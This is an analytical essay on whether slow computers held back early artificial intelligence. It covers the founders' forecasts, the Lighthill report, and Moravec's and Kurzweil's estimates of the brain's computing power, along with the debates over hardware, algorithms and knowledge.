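# Did slow computers hold back artificial intelligence? Hardware, algorithms and knowledge as explanations of the field's pace

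## The question and its terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do what people do by thinking, such as using language, recognising objects, proving theorems and learning from experience. The field took its name from a 1955 research proposal, and from then until about 2010 it progressed far more slowly than its founders had expected. Programs got better at particular tasks, but none had the general ability of a person, and goals that had looked modest, such as transcribing speech or translating a scientific text, took decades to reach. Progress since then has been fast, which bears on an old disagreement about what caused the delay: slow computers, missing ideas, or too little knowledge in the programs.

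### What the founders predicted

McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, asked for ten people and two months. They thought that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" in one summer on problems such as language, abstraction and self-improvement in machines. Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who built some of the first AI programs with Allen Newell, predicted in a 1957 talk that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it, and that a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the wording. Simon (1998), in an email headed *citation needed for your prediction about chess*, counted four such predictions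 and pointed to his 1958 paper with Newell. A computer first beat the reigning world champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

Marvin Minsky, another of the Dartmouth proposers, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. For the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) traced this forecast and others, including several by the mathematician I. J. Good, to their original sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was about twenty years off, or around 1979. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, give or take ten years.

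Some of the most quoted predictions are weaker than they look. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable within twenty years of "any work that a man can do", but Muehlhauser points out that Simon, in the same passage, expected people to keep the advantage in jobs done in rough and changeable surroundings. In 1970 *Life* magazine reported that Minsky had promised a machine of average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contains plain errors on other matters. Not everyone shared the optimism, either. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27 per cent expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, and 42 per cent thought them more than fifty years away. The failures that need explaining are therefore those of forecasts like the one Minsky did write in 1967, in which he allowed the field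 a whole generation.

### The Lighthill report

By the early 1970s, disappointment with AI was official, at least in Britain. The Science Research Council, the country's main funder of university science, asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician best known for his work on fluids, to review AI from outside the field. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) presents his survey together with comments from other scientists. Lighthill based the survey on two months of reading and talking to researchers, and he called it a highly personal view.

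In his survey, *Part I Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill wrote that most workers in the field confessed to "a pronounced feeling of disappointment" with the previous twenty-five years. Speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, enormous spending on machine translation had produced little of use, and chess programs played like county-club amateurs. He added that most people who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect highly general systems, able to learn and to handle a large body of knowledge, before the end of the century. They were right, but some of the scientists who wrote to him in 1972 expected machines to exceed human intelligence by 2000.

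Lighthill also offered a diagnosis, singling out the combinatorial explosion, the explosive growth in the number of ways to combine the elements of a problem as the elements become more numerous. If every chess position allows 30 moves, a program that examines every line of play must look at 30 positions to see one move ahead, 900 to see two and 27,000 to see three. A computer 1,000 times faster lets the program see only about two moves further in the same time. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". Programs succeeded where programmers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge about one subject. His example was Dendral, which infers the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a record of the masses of its fragments. He gave some weight to hardware too, complaining of the computer time that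 a robot needed to tell everyday objects apart and the large capacity that even a little natural language demanded.

McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"* accepted much of the record but rejected Lighthill's reading of it. McCarthy wrote that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. He considered the need to put in knowledge a central research problem, which Lighthill had mistaken for a disappointment, because nobody yet had a fully general way to represent facts about the world in a program. McCarthy did concede that the field had one embarrassment. Every so often somebody devised a general scheme that was supposed to fit any problem, such as Simon and Newell's General Problem Solver (GPS), and published predictions based on it. He wrote that the goals might have been achieved if the inventors had been right about their schemes,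 so on his account the forecasts failed because the ideas behind them were wrong.

British confidence in AI collapsed for almost a decade, according to the overview that accompanies the report by Lighthill and colleagues. Elsewhere the mood changed more gradually. Muehlhauser found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders.

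### Three explanations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, argued that computers were too slow. McCarthy and others argued that the field lacked ideas that faster computers would not supply, however fast they became. Edward Feigenbaum, who helped create Dendral, and Douglas Lenat, who set out to write down everyday knowledge in a form that machines could use, argued that programs knew too little about the world.

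Most of these people gave the other explanations some weight. McCarthy and colleagues granted in 1955 that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but named as the major obstacle "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Moravec, in a reply to critics on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, wrote that human intuition requires "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", meaning trillions of operations per second and trillions of bytes. *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, from Minsky's laboratory, the M.I.T. Artificial Intelligence Project, lists both more unified programming techniques and "packaged collections of knowledge" among its long-range aims. The disagreement is over which shortage, of computing power, ideas or knowledge,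 held up the rest.

### Units and definitions

Computing power is the number of operations that a machine, or all the machines working on a task, can perform. Moravec measured it as a rate in MIPS, millions of instructions per second, where an instruction is one elementary step such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. A machine of 1 MIPS, roughly the speed at which Moravec thought AI research had been stuck for decades, executes 86.4 billion instructions in a day. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers stored in a computer's version of scientific notation. Total FLOP measure an amount of work, so they suit a training run, the process in which a learning program sets its internal values from examples.

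Hardware progress means more operations per second, or per dollar, with the program unchanged. *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, a notice from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defines algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of hardware. A new program might reach the same result in fewer operations, or a better result in the same number.

Tested knowledge means the facts, rules, examples and settings that builders keep in a system because checks showed they improved its results. It includes the weights in a chess program's scoring formula, if trial games showed they helped, and well-checked rules about how molecules break up. Tested knowledge overlaps with algorithms. Lighthill used "heuristic" for stored human experience, and McCarthy objected that it usually means a device for cutting down a search. A rule such as "look at captures first"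 both stores experience and cuts down a search.

### Dividing a speed-up

Suppose a job that once took 1,000 seconds now takes 1 second, because machines have become 100 times faster and a better program needs only a tenth of the operations. The two gains multiply to give a 1,000-fold speedup. How much of that speedup is due to the faster machines?

Counting the seconds saved gives no stable answer. Bring in the faster machine first and it saves 990 seconds, leaving 9 for the program to save. Bring in the better program first and it saves 900, leaving 99 for the machine. Logarithms remove this dependence on the order, because they turn multiplication into addition:

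log₁₀ 1,000 = log₁₀ 100 + log₁₀ 10, that is, 3 = 2 + 1.

Hardware supplied two of the three factors of ten and has two thirds of the credit. The program has the other third.

The choice of scale matters with real figures too. Robin Hanson's post *why does hardware grow like algorithms*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, quotes an estimate that one set of optimisation calculations became 43 million times faster, with processors contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000. Comparing these factors directly makes algorithms look 43 times as important as processors. On the logarithmic scale, algorithms get about 61 per cent of the credit and processors 39 per cent.

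Often nobody has timed the old program on the new machine, so software's share of progress is estimated as the remainder. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes subtracting the approximate contribution of hardware from overall progress. The remainder includes tested knowledge as well as algorithms, and it also includes any error in the hardware estimate. Grace judged that algorithmic gains in the areas she examined were roughly 50 to 100 per cent as large as hardware gains, which would attribute between half and two thirds of the progress to hardware.

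Even with accurate figures, the division of credit can mislead, because a method may help only on large machines. Suppose an old method needs n² operations for a problem of size n, and a new one needs 1,000n. On a machine that can perform a million operations in the time available, both methods reach problems of size 1,000, and the new one needs more operations for anything smaller. On a machine 100 times faster, the old method reaches size 10,000, where the new one needs a tenth as many operations. The logarithmic rule gives the new method a third of the credit for the 1,000-fold gain at that size, yet nobody with the old machine had a reason to use it. A change whose benefit grows with the computing power used is called a scale-dependent improvement, and researchers have reported such changes in language models.

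Faster machines also help researchers find methods. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1976) argued that more power would let people run rival schemes that were then impractical, compare them by experiment and use the results to improve them. McCarthy gave an example in his reply to Lighthill, though he was making a different point. The first chess programmers assumed that the skill lay in the scoring formula, but experiments showed that the choice of which lines to examine mattered more. Such an improvement counts as algorithmic, even though finding it took computer time. Slow machines may also have led to some algorithmic progress, since Moravec complained that they forced researchers to spend their effort looking for efficient methods.

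### Necessary, sufficient or pace-setting

The statement that computers were too slow can stand for several different claims, and evidence for one of them need not support another.

More computing power was *necessary* if no program, however clever, could have done the task on the machines of the day. McCarthy rejected this claim for human-level intelligence in his *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), writing that the computers of the time could achieve it if programmed well enough. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled this view as the orthodoxy in AI when he was McCarthy's student. One way to test necessity is to run a modern program on an old machine. If it performs the task well, more computing power was not necessary for that task.

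Computing power was *sufficient* if the methods of the day would have worked on a fast enough machine. Moravec came close to saying so in 1976, when he wrote that most AI problems already had brute-force solutions that were impractical only because of the machines of the time. McCarthy doubted this too, seeing no guarantee that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, a thousand times more than Moravec thought necessary. The obvious test is to run an old program on a modern machine.

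Computing power *set the pace* if performance improved about as fast as hardware did because everything else the work needed was already available or appeared soon after the hardware could use it. Moravec (1998) claimed in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* that AI performance tends to improve at the rate at which researchers get faster hardware. This claim is compatible with new ideas being indispensable, as long as they appeared soon after the hardware could use them. Computing power can also be necessary without setting the pace. If machines became fast enough for a task in 1980 but the method for it appeared in 2000, the task needed the machines, but its date depended on the method. Testing the claim requires records of performance and hardware over the same years. Even if the two rose at the same rate, the cause would remain uncertain, because the available methods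 and data were also growing over those decades.

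## Moravec's case that computers were too slow

Hans Moravec came to his view through work on robot vision. As John McCarthy's student in the early 1970s, he wrote programs that judged distance from pairs of pictures. He recalled in 2004 that the laboratory's mainframe, a PDP-10, was far too slow to do even this in real time. Matching the work of a whole nervous system would have required a still faster computer. In *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, Moravec (1976) estimated that computers fell short by a factor of about a million and gave this as a reason for AI's disappointing progress.

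### Power first, refinement later

The essay opens with animals. Octopuses and squid evolved large brains independently of vertebrates, and birds learn with brain regions that mammals lack. Moravec concluded that intelligence need not be so hard to construct, since natural selection had produced it several times by trial and error. He described an octopus that, after many failed attempts to get a lobster out of a corked fishbowl, wrapped three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. The birds fit less well with the rest of his case, because his later estimates depend on brain size. He wrote that crows and ravens rival the highest mammals with brains that flight has kept small. If so, brain size is a loose guide to ability.

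He then compared AI to aviation. Birds, bats and insects had shown that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people achieved it. In his view, people lacked an engine with enough power for its weight. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft struggled, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly. Engineers learned the finer points of lift and turbulence most easily once they had some poor aeroplanes to experiment with. He thought AI researchers were trying to design the perfect aeroplane without an engine, because they were looking for efficient methods that might not exist when they already knew brute-force methods that take an enormous number of operations.

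Faster computers help only if there is a method that can use the extra power, and Moravec did not say in that passage which brute-force methods he meant. McCarthy disputed this point in his comments on the essay. The benefit of speed also depends on how quickly the computation grows with the size of the task. On a machine a million times faster, Lighthill's chess program would search only about four moves further ahead, but a program that filters a picture point by point could process a million times as many points. Vision, Moravec's own subject, has many tasks of this kind, and there a shortage of computing power does look like the main obstacle.

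### The estimate of 1976

Moravec tried to measure the shortage by comparing a PDP-10 with human sight. His unit was a simple operation applied across a whole picture, such as subtracting from each point the average of its surroundings, which brings out edges. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, so he took a picture to be a million points, and he assumed that the eye handles ten pictures a second. The visual cortex, by his reckoning, is a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one such operation. He therefore treated it as a stack of a thousand operations, all at work on every picture:

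1,000 operations × 10 pictures per second = 10,000 operations per second.

On a PDP-10, tightly written code needed at least 10 seconds to apply one operation to a picture of 256 by 256 points. A full-sized picture of a million points has about 16 times as many, so it would take 160 seconds. At 10,000 operations per second, the visual system performs 1.6 million in that time. Moravec divided this figure by ten, because a programmable machine can skip operations that a particular picture does not need, and rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s. Programs in interpreted Lisp, the language of much AI research, would have required 10 to 100 times as many.

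The weak point in Moravec's estimate is the figure of a thousand layers for the visual system. Physiologists had studied the first few in some detail, and he assumed that each of the others did as much computation.

Moravec's other estimate covered the whole brain and used information theory, counting how many different states a system can reach in a given time. He supposed that the brain has 40 billion neurons, each able to switch between firing and not firing every thousandth of a second, which gives 40 trillion bits per second. A PDP-10 executed about a million instructions a second, each a choice among 2²⁷ combinations of instruction and storage location, which gives at most 27 million bits per second. The brain's figure is about 1.5 million times higher. Moravec lowered the computer's figure to 8.5 million bits per second because the same instructions in a different order often give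 the same result, but he made no such deduction for neurons.

Most of this gap exists because computers are built to be programmable, as Moravec partly acknowledged. A processor of 100,000 components that engineers could rewire for each new task would reach about a trillion bits per second on his measure, and the brain would be only 40 times faster. But they would have to design the wiring for every task.

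Moravec expected the gap to close within a decade. The price of an electronic function had been falling tenfold every five years, and he thought mass-produced microprocessors would bring a hundredfold fall in the next five years, followed by the usual tenfold fall in the five after that. In 1976 a million dollars bought about a thousand small computers, each somewhat weaker than a PDP-10. He expected the same money to buy the equivalent of a million of them ten years later.

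In 1976 Moravec offered two explanations for why others in AI had not drawn the same conclusion. Early researchers had worried that their machines were too small, he wrote, but later suppressed the thought because they could do nothing about it and saying so might make AI look impractical to its funders. He also accused leading figures of wanting AI to resemble theoretical physics, with laws of intelligence to discover, and of disdaining the idea that the problems were ones of engineering and scale.

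According to Moravec's *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), programs that drew inferences or played games performed at a modest human level on the machines of the 1970s, so the researchers who wrote them had little reason to want faster computers. Vision researchers did, because a single image filled the memory of a 1-MIPS computer and serious analysis of it took hours. Moravec traced the difference to evolution. People use tens of billions of neurons to process about a digit of arithmetic a second, so almost any computer looks powerful by comparison, but they see extremely well after hundreds of millions of years of selection for sight.

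### The retina as a yardstick

By 1998 Moravec had a simpler calculation, which starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Physiologists know what much of it does, and programmers had written software for similar jobs. Moravec took the retina to report on a million patches of the image, indicating edges or motion in each, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection. Hence

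1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

Moravec estimated that the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his figure of 1,000 MIPS for the retina by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain. He thought Deep Blue's chess victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 supported this estimate.

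The factor of 100,000 does not follow from the dimensions in the paper. Moravec described a retina less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre of that thickness has a volume of 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain is 30,000 times larger. For the brain to be 100,000 times larger, the retina would have to be just over half a centimetre on each side.

Real retinas are far bigger than Moravec assumed. Webvision's *Facts and Figures Concerning the Human Retina*, part of an online textbook, gives an area of 1,094 square millimetres, or nearly 11 square centimetres. At half a millimetre thick, such a retina has a volume of 0.55 cubic centimetres, and the brain is about 2,700 times larger. Webvision gives smaller thicknesses for particular regions, from about 0.1 to 0.32 millimetres, which would make the brain about 4,300 to 14,000 times larger than the retina.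 With the rest of Moravec's method unchanged, these ratios put the brain's computing power at roughly 3 to 14 million MIPS, between 7 and 36 times less than he estimated.

Moravec's article of 2000 offers a partial defence, because in it he counted only the circuitry that detects edges and motion, a patch a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide, and left out the light-sensitive cells. If the patch is a disc, the ratio is about 48,000. But if the same layer covers the area that anatomists measure, the ratio falls back to 14,000. Moravec called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

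The journal that carried the 1998 paper also published comments on it, with Moravec's replies. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, found the hypothesis provocative and hopeful but complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections. Moravec cheerfully agreed that he had written a popular chapter. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, questioned the extrapolation because the retina is a flat, highly specialised structure and may be a poor sample of the brain. He also preferred to compare neuron counts, which he put at 100 million in the retina and between 100 billion and a trillion in the brain, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. From this he wrongly concluded that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. Sandberg's ratio is smaller than Moravec's, so it lowers the estimate for the brain to between 1 million and 10 million MIPS,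 which would make Moravec's number 10 to 100 times too large.

Moravec's account of how his estimates changed supports this. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by counting neurons and got 10 trillion operations per second, or 10 million MIPS. He later scaled by volume instead, which he says raised the estimate tenfold, to 100 million MIPS, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

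Moravec defended scaling by volume in his reply to Sandberg. He argued that two small neurons use about as much of an animal's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize useful computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. A large neuron with thousands of connections might compute as much as dozens of small ones. He admitted that the retina could be a misleading guide. It has to be thin and transparent and matters greatly for survival, so it may be unusually dense in computation, which would make his estimate for the brain too high. But tissue free of those constraints might have evolved better solutions, which would make the estimate too low.

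Another of Sandberg's estimates did exceed Moravec's. He assumed that the cortex contains about 100 million columns of neurons, joined by 100 trillion links that each carry 100 signals a second. At one instruction per signal, the total is 10 billion MIPS. Moravec replied that the number of switching events is a poor measure of useful computation, although he had counted them himself in 1976.

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy on the brain's computing power, Joseph Carlsmith gave less weight to estimates like Moravec's, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody is sure how much computation it would take to fully replicate the retina's functions.

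All these figures, from 1 million to 10 billion MIPS, are at least a million times what AI programs had before 1990. Correcting the retina's dimensions moves a forecast by only three to five years if power doubles annually. None of the figures rules out a program that gets the same result with less computation. Moravec himself rated a person's ability to do general-purpose calculation at under a millionth of a MIPS. A computer therefore needs almost none of the brain's estimated power to match a person at arithmetic, and McCarthy's side could hope that the same was true of reasoning.

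### The big freeze

Even if human-level AI needed a million times more computer power, that would not explain why AI failed to progress steadily as computers improved. Moravec's explanation is the most original part of his case. He wrote that general computer power grew about 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, while the power available to an AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. He called this the big freeze. Computers became cheaper, but the sum AI researchers could spend on each one fell nearly as fast. The table combines the machines he named with the prices he gave.

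| Period | Typical machine for AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1950s | IBM 704 | That of the largest computers of the day | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
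| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Politics explains the early rows. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 frightened the United States into supporting even long shots such as AI, though at a moderate level. Military-related funding then shrank with the end of the Vietnam War, and AI laboratories used ageing equipment through the 1970s while the weapons laboratories kept buying new supercomputers. Funding rose again in the early 1980s, but many more research groups shared it. Moravec (1998) used somewhat different prices in *Power and Presence*, starting from $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, and described the same decline.

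Moravec's figures are consistent with each other. By his account, computing power for a given price doubled every two years until 1980 and every 18 months in the 1980s. Ten doublings followed by nearly seven more give an increase of about 100,000-fold. If the price of an AI researcher's machine fell 10,000-fold over the same years, its speed would have risen only tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 MIPS.

By 1990 computers could hardly get any cheaper, so all the improvement went into speed. The computing power available to AI programs reached 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, which amounted to nine doublings in the eight years after 1990.

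The freeze was in the speed of the machine running any one program. AI as a whole had far more computing power in 1990 than in 1960, because the number of machines had multiplied. A typical researcher probably had more too. In 1976 Moravec estimated that time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, left each user of a PDP-10 with about a tenth of its power. The owner of a Sun-3 had the whole machine day and night, a tenfold gain by that estimate, in the middle of the freeze. If progress depends on how many experiments a field can run, there was no freeze. Moravec's argument requires that progress depend on the size of each program. He had good grounds for thinking so in vision and robotics, where a program must keep up with a camera or a moving vehicle.

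Moravec argued that speed mattered because programs improved once computers became faster. Tracking a white line took 1 MIPS, following patches of grey took 10 and following a road took 100. In 1980 a robot called the Stanford Cart needed five hours to steer itself through a 30-metre obstacle course, and by the mid-1990s experimental vehicles were driving across the United States with little help. Programs that read printed text began to work well at around 10 MIPS, and above 100 MIPS they began to learn unfamiliar typefaces from examples. He said speech recognition, including the Sphinx-II program of 1992, followed the same pattern. He thought the fields that had always had large computers, such as chess and the search for oil, had been spared the freeze.

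Moravec also gave an example from pure reasoning. In 1996 a program called EQP at Argonne National Laboratory proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The program ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer. At 1 MIPS the same run would have taken nearly five years.

These successes do not separate the effects of faster machines and better programs, because both arrived together. The programs that learned typefaces used a different method from their hand-built predecessors, and Moravec linked the timing of this change to computer speed. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from code pared down by hand, whereas a 100-MIPS program could weigh so many possibilities that only automatic learning could set all its adjustable values. Such learning is a scale-dependent improvement, so it fits his account well.

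An advance in Moravec's own laboratory fits his case less well. He wanted robots to build three-dimensional maps of their surroundings, which for years had seemed to need too much computation. In 1992, according to Moravec, his group found ways to cut the computation a hundredfold. By 2000 the program, running at 1,000 MIPS, could process more than one camera view per second, fast enough for a robot moving slowly indoors. Without the 1992 improvements, the same computer would have processed about one view every hundred seconds. Moravec's desktop machine in 1992 ran at 20 MIPS, so the hardware improved fiftyfold and the program a hundredfold. By the logarithmic rule, the better program accounts for slightly more than half of the combined improvement, although Moravec offered this field as proof that hardware set the pace.

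### Whose computer counts?

The economist Robin Hanson found an ambiguity in Moravec's claim that the computing power available to AI researchers stood still from 1960 to 1990. Moravec had compared the supercomputers of the AI pioneers in 1960 with the typical workstation of 1990. Hanson wrote that if progress depends on the median researcher's machine, a funder could speed up AI greatly by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If progress depends on the best machine available to any AI researcher, Moravec had to show that the best machines had not become faster either, and Hanson believed that some researchers had used Connection Machine supercomputers before 1990.

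Moravec replied that AI had never been able to afford a supercomputer. He said the few million dollars spent on the field over decades would not have bought a serious one, let alone paid for its upkeep. That is hard to reconcile with his own list of prices, on which single AI machines cost a million dollars or more until the end of the 1970s. More convincingly, he pointed out that nearly all supercomputers belonged to the laboratories that designed nuclear weapons or to the National Security Agency, which broke codes, and that even the national weather service used less powerful machines. The supercomputers that played chess were being tested before delivery to the weapons laboratories. He added that a minor reason AI lacked supercomputers was that McCarthy and others believed it did not need such power.

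Some AI laboratories did have a Connection Machine, which the company Thinking Machines built from thousands of tiny processors linked in a grid. Several places, including the research institute SRI, received a CM-2 with 4,096 processors. Moravec spent a sabbatical at the company in 1992 and tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot-mapping program on the machine. The program had to repeatedly realign two grids of data, and each realignment required slow communication between processors. He never got more than about 40 MIPS from the machine. His Sparc-2 desktop workstation gave 20, so two of them would have matched it and been cheaper and less trouble. Other users had the same experience, he said, and the CM-2s in AI laboratories saw little use.

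Moravec had anticipated this difficulty. Much of the 1976 essay is a design for a network through which any processor could send a message to any other, with delivery in one or two microseconds for a thousand processors. The essay dismisses the fixed wiring of existing parallel machines as lackluster. The CM-2 supports him insofar as it shows that a machine's nominal power can greatly exceed what a given program can use. But he ran his test in 1992, and 40 MIPS would have been forty times the power of a mid-1980s Sun-3. The comparison with his Sparc-2 therefore does not explain why such machines could not have ended the freeze a few years sooner. He explained that with the more general observation that special-purpose computers took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary ones offered the same power for less.

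### Fewer researchers with bigger machines

Moravec also considered a suggestion to dismiss most of the field's researchers. Moving all the equipment to 1 per cent of the laboratories would have given each of them 100 times the computing power, equal to about seven years of hardware progress, but he guessed that the political fallout would have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that the remaining researchers would still be better off, since a tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the people would give each ten times as much as before. The seven-year figure also assumes that computing power doubles every year, as it did in the 1990s. In the 1960s and 1970s it doubled every two years, so a hundredfold gain was equal to thirteen years of progress.

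A few days later Moravec proposed a small model. He assumed that a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, that a workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, and that computing power for a given price doubles every year. He also assumed that human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times more than the first workstation. That takes about twenty doublings, so 1,000 researchers with one workstation each reach the goal in year 20. If half the researchers are cut and the rest get machines twice as powerful, the hardware is ready in year 19. With 125 researchers, each has eight times the power, and the hardware is ready in year 17. With ten, each has a $10 million supercomputer, 100 times as powerful as a workstation, and the hardware is ready in year 14.

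Concentrating equipment a hundredfold therefore gains only six years. In his calculation, Moravec redirected only the money for computers. Spending the saved salaries on hardware as well would gain about one more year. He did not recommend this concentration, because he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in fourteen years. He wrote that discoveries depend partly on luck, and that luck depends on "having enough lottery tickets".

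In the model, hardware fixes the date because Moravec assumed that researchers would have made every necessary discovery by then. His doubts about the ten researchers remove that assumption. Hanson replied that a complete model would have to include the number of trials the work needs and how the rate of successful trials depends on both people and machines. He added that if a million researchers could work as efficiently as a thousand, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Anyone who finds that plan absurd believes that some of the work has to happen in sequence or build on earlier results, and cannot wait for the computers.

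When pressed on how far his claim went, Moravec qualified it. He was sure that "other bottlenecks would come to the fore" if a few researchers received 100 teraops overnight, which is 100 million MIPS, his own estimate for a human brain. His claim was therefore that computing power set the field's pace under the conditions of the time, when it grew gradually and researchers could adapt their programs along the way, not that enough hardware would produce human-level AI with the methods of 1998.

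### The choice of fields

Hanson also objected to Moravec's evidence. Moravec had seen performance keep up with hardware in chess, image analysis, and the recognition of speech and handwriting. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had long avoided those fields because they thought progress there was limited by computing power. They had instead chosen work that they believed was limited by how much knowledge their programs had, and they blamed their slow progress on how much they still had to put in. A sample of hardware-limited problems will show performance rising with hardware, whatever is true of the rest of AI.

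Moravec answered that Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and McCarthy had made a giant mistake in trying to reach full intelligence by "skimming off the conscious surface of human thought". He argued that most of what people know how to do is unconscious, and that this unconscious part needed the terabytes of knowledge as well as the teraops. Hanson then asked directly whether faster computers would also speed up the acquisition of all that knowledge. Moravec replied with the concession about other bottlenecks and an appeal to evolution, which had produced intelligence in no more than about 10¹⁸ trials of survival. He gave no example of a field that had been short of knowledge and then advanced rapidly when its computers improved.

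Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on computational intelligence at a Polish university, made the same point with an example from the 1980s. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences per second its machines would perform, but it achieved little. Duch thought AI needed speed, but also ways to represent complicated knowledge and a suitable structure for the whole system. Moravec asked in return whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about 1,000 times smaller than a person's, he said, whereas AI's computers had fallen short of the human brain by a factor of a hundred million. If that comparison is sound, it strongly supports the view that computers during the freeze were not powerful enough for human-level intelligence, but it doesn't show how much sooner the field would have advanced with more powerful ones.

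## Kurzweil's case and how the forecasts fared

Ray Kurzweil, who had built machines that read print and recognised speech, agreed with Moravec that slow computers were holding AI back. He counted the brain's operations differently and proposed a theory of why computing would keep getting cheaper. He also tried to fill the largest gap in Moravec's case by arguing that the software would be ready soon after the hardware.

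### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treated technology as a form of evolution in which each generation of tools helps people make the next. For example, engineers design new chips on computers that contain the old ones. Progress therefore compounds, and a quantity such as computer speed per dollar grows by a constant factor each year. Kurzweil added a second feedback, in which a technology attracts more investment as it becomes cheaper, so the growth rate itself should rise.

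As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the inflation-adjusted speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers. The speed that a given sum could buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The trend ran through five kinds of machine, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, describes only the last of these. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and some other technology to take over.

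The growth continued but stopped accelerating. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001. He puts the gain between 1969 and 2016 at 2.8 billion-fold, which works out at one doubling every eighteen months. In *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a retired programmer who blogs as polymath07 calculated a doubling time of 18.4 months from the book's main chart and noticed that the line is flat from 1978 to 1988. Kurzweil called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph" in an interview with Science Friday, whereas his surprising finding in 2001 had been that the line curved upwards.

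Kurzweil claimed that the law holds for technology in general. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* accuses him of picking examples that fit and ignoring the many technologies that do not. The criticism is fair, but it hardly weakens his argument about AI, which only requires the price of computing to fall.

### Counting the brain's operations

Moravec had scaled up from the retina, whereas Kurzweil counted connections between neurons. In a magazine column, Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, assumed 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, every one of them performing 200 calculations a second:

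10¹¹ neurons × 10³ connections × 200 per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

He used the same figure in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and rounded it to 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). By 2024, as polymath07 noticed, his estimate had fallen to 10¹⁴. That is 100 million MIPS, the same as Moravec's 1998 estimate.

The least certain factor in Kurzweil's 1992 calculation is the 200 calculations a second he assumed for each connection. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, instead counts the signals that connections carry. It puts the number of connections at 1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴, more than Kurzweil assumed, but estimates that neurons fire only 0.1 to 2 times a second. That gives 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ signals a second, at least 30 times below Kurzweil's 1992 figure. His own 10¹⁴ connections, at one signal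 a second each, would give exactly the estimate he made in 2024.

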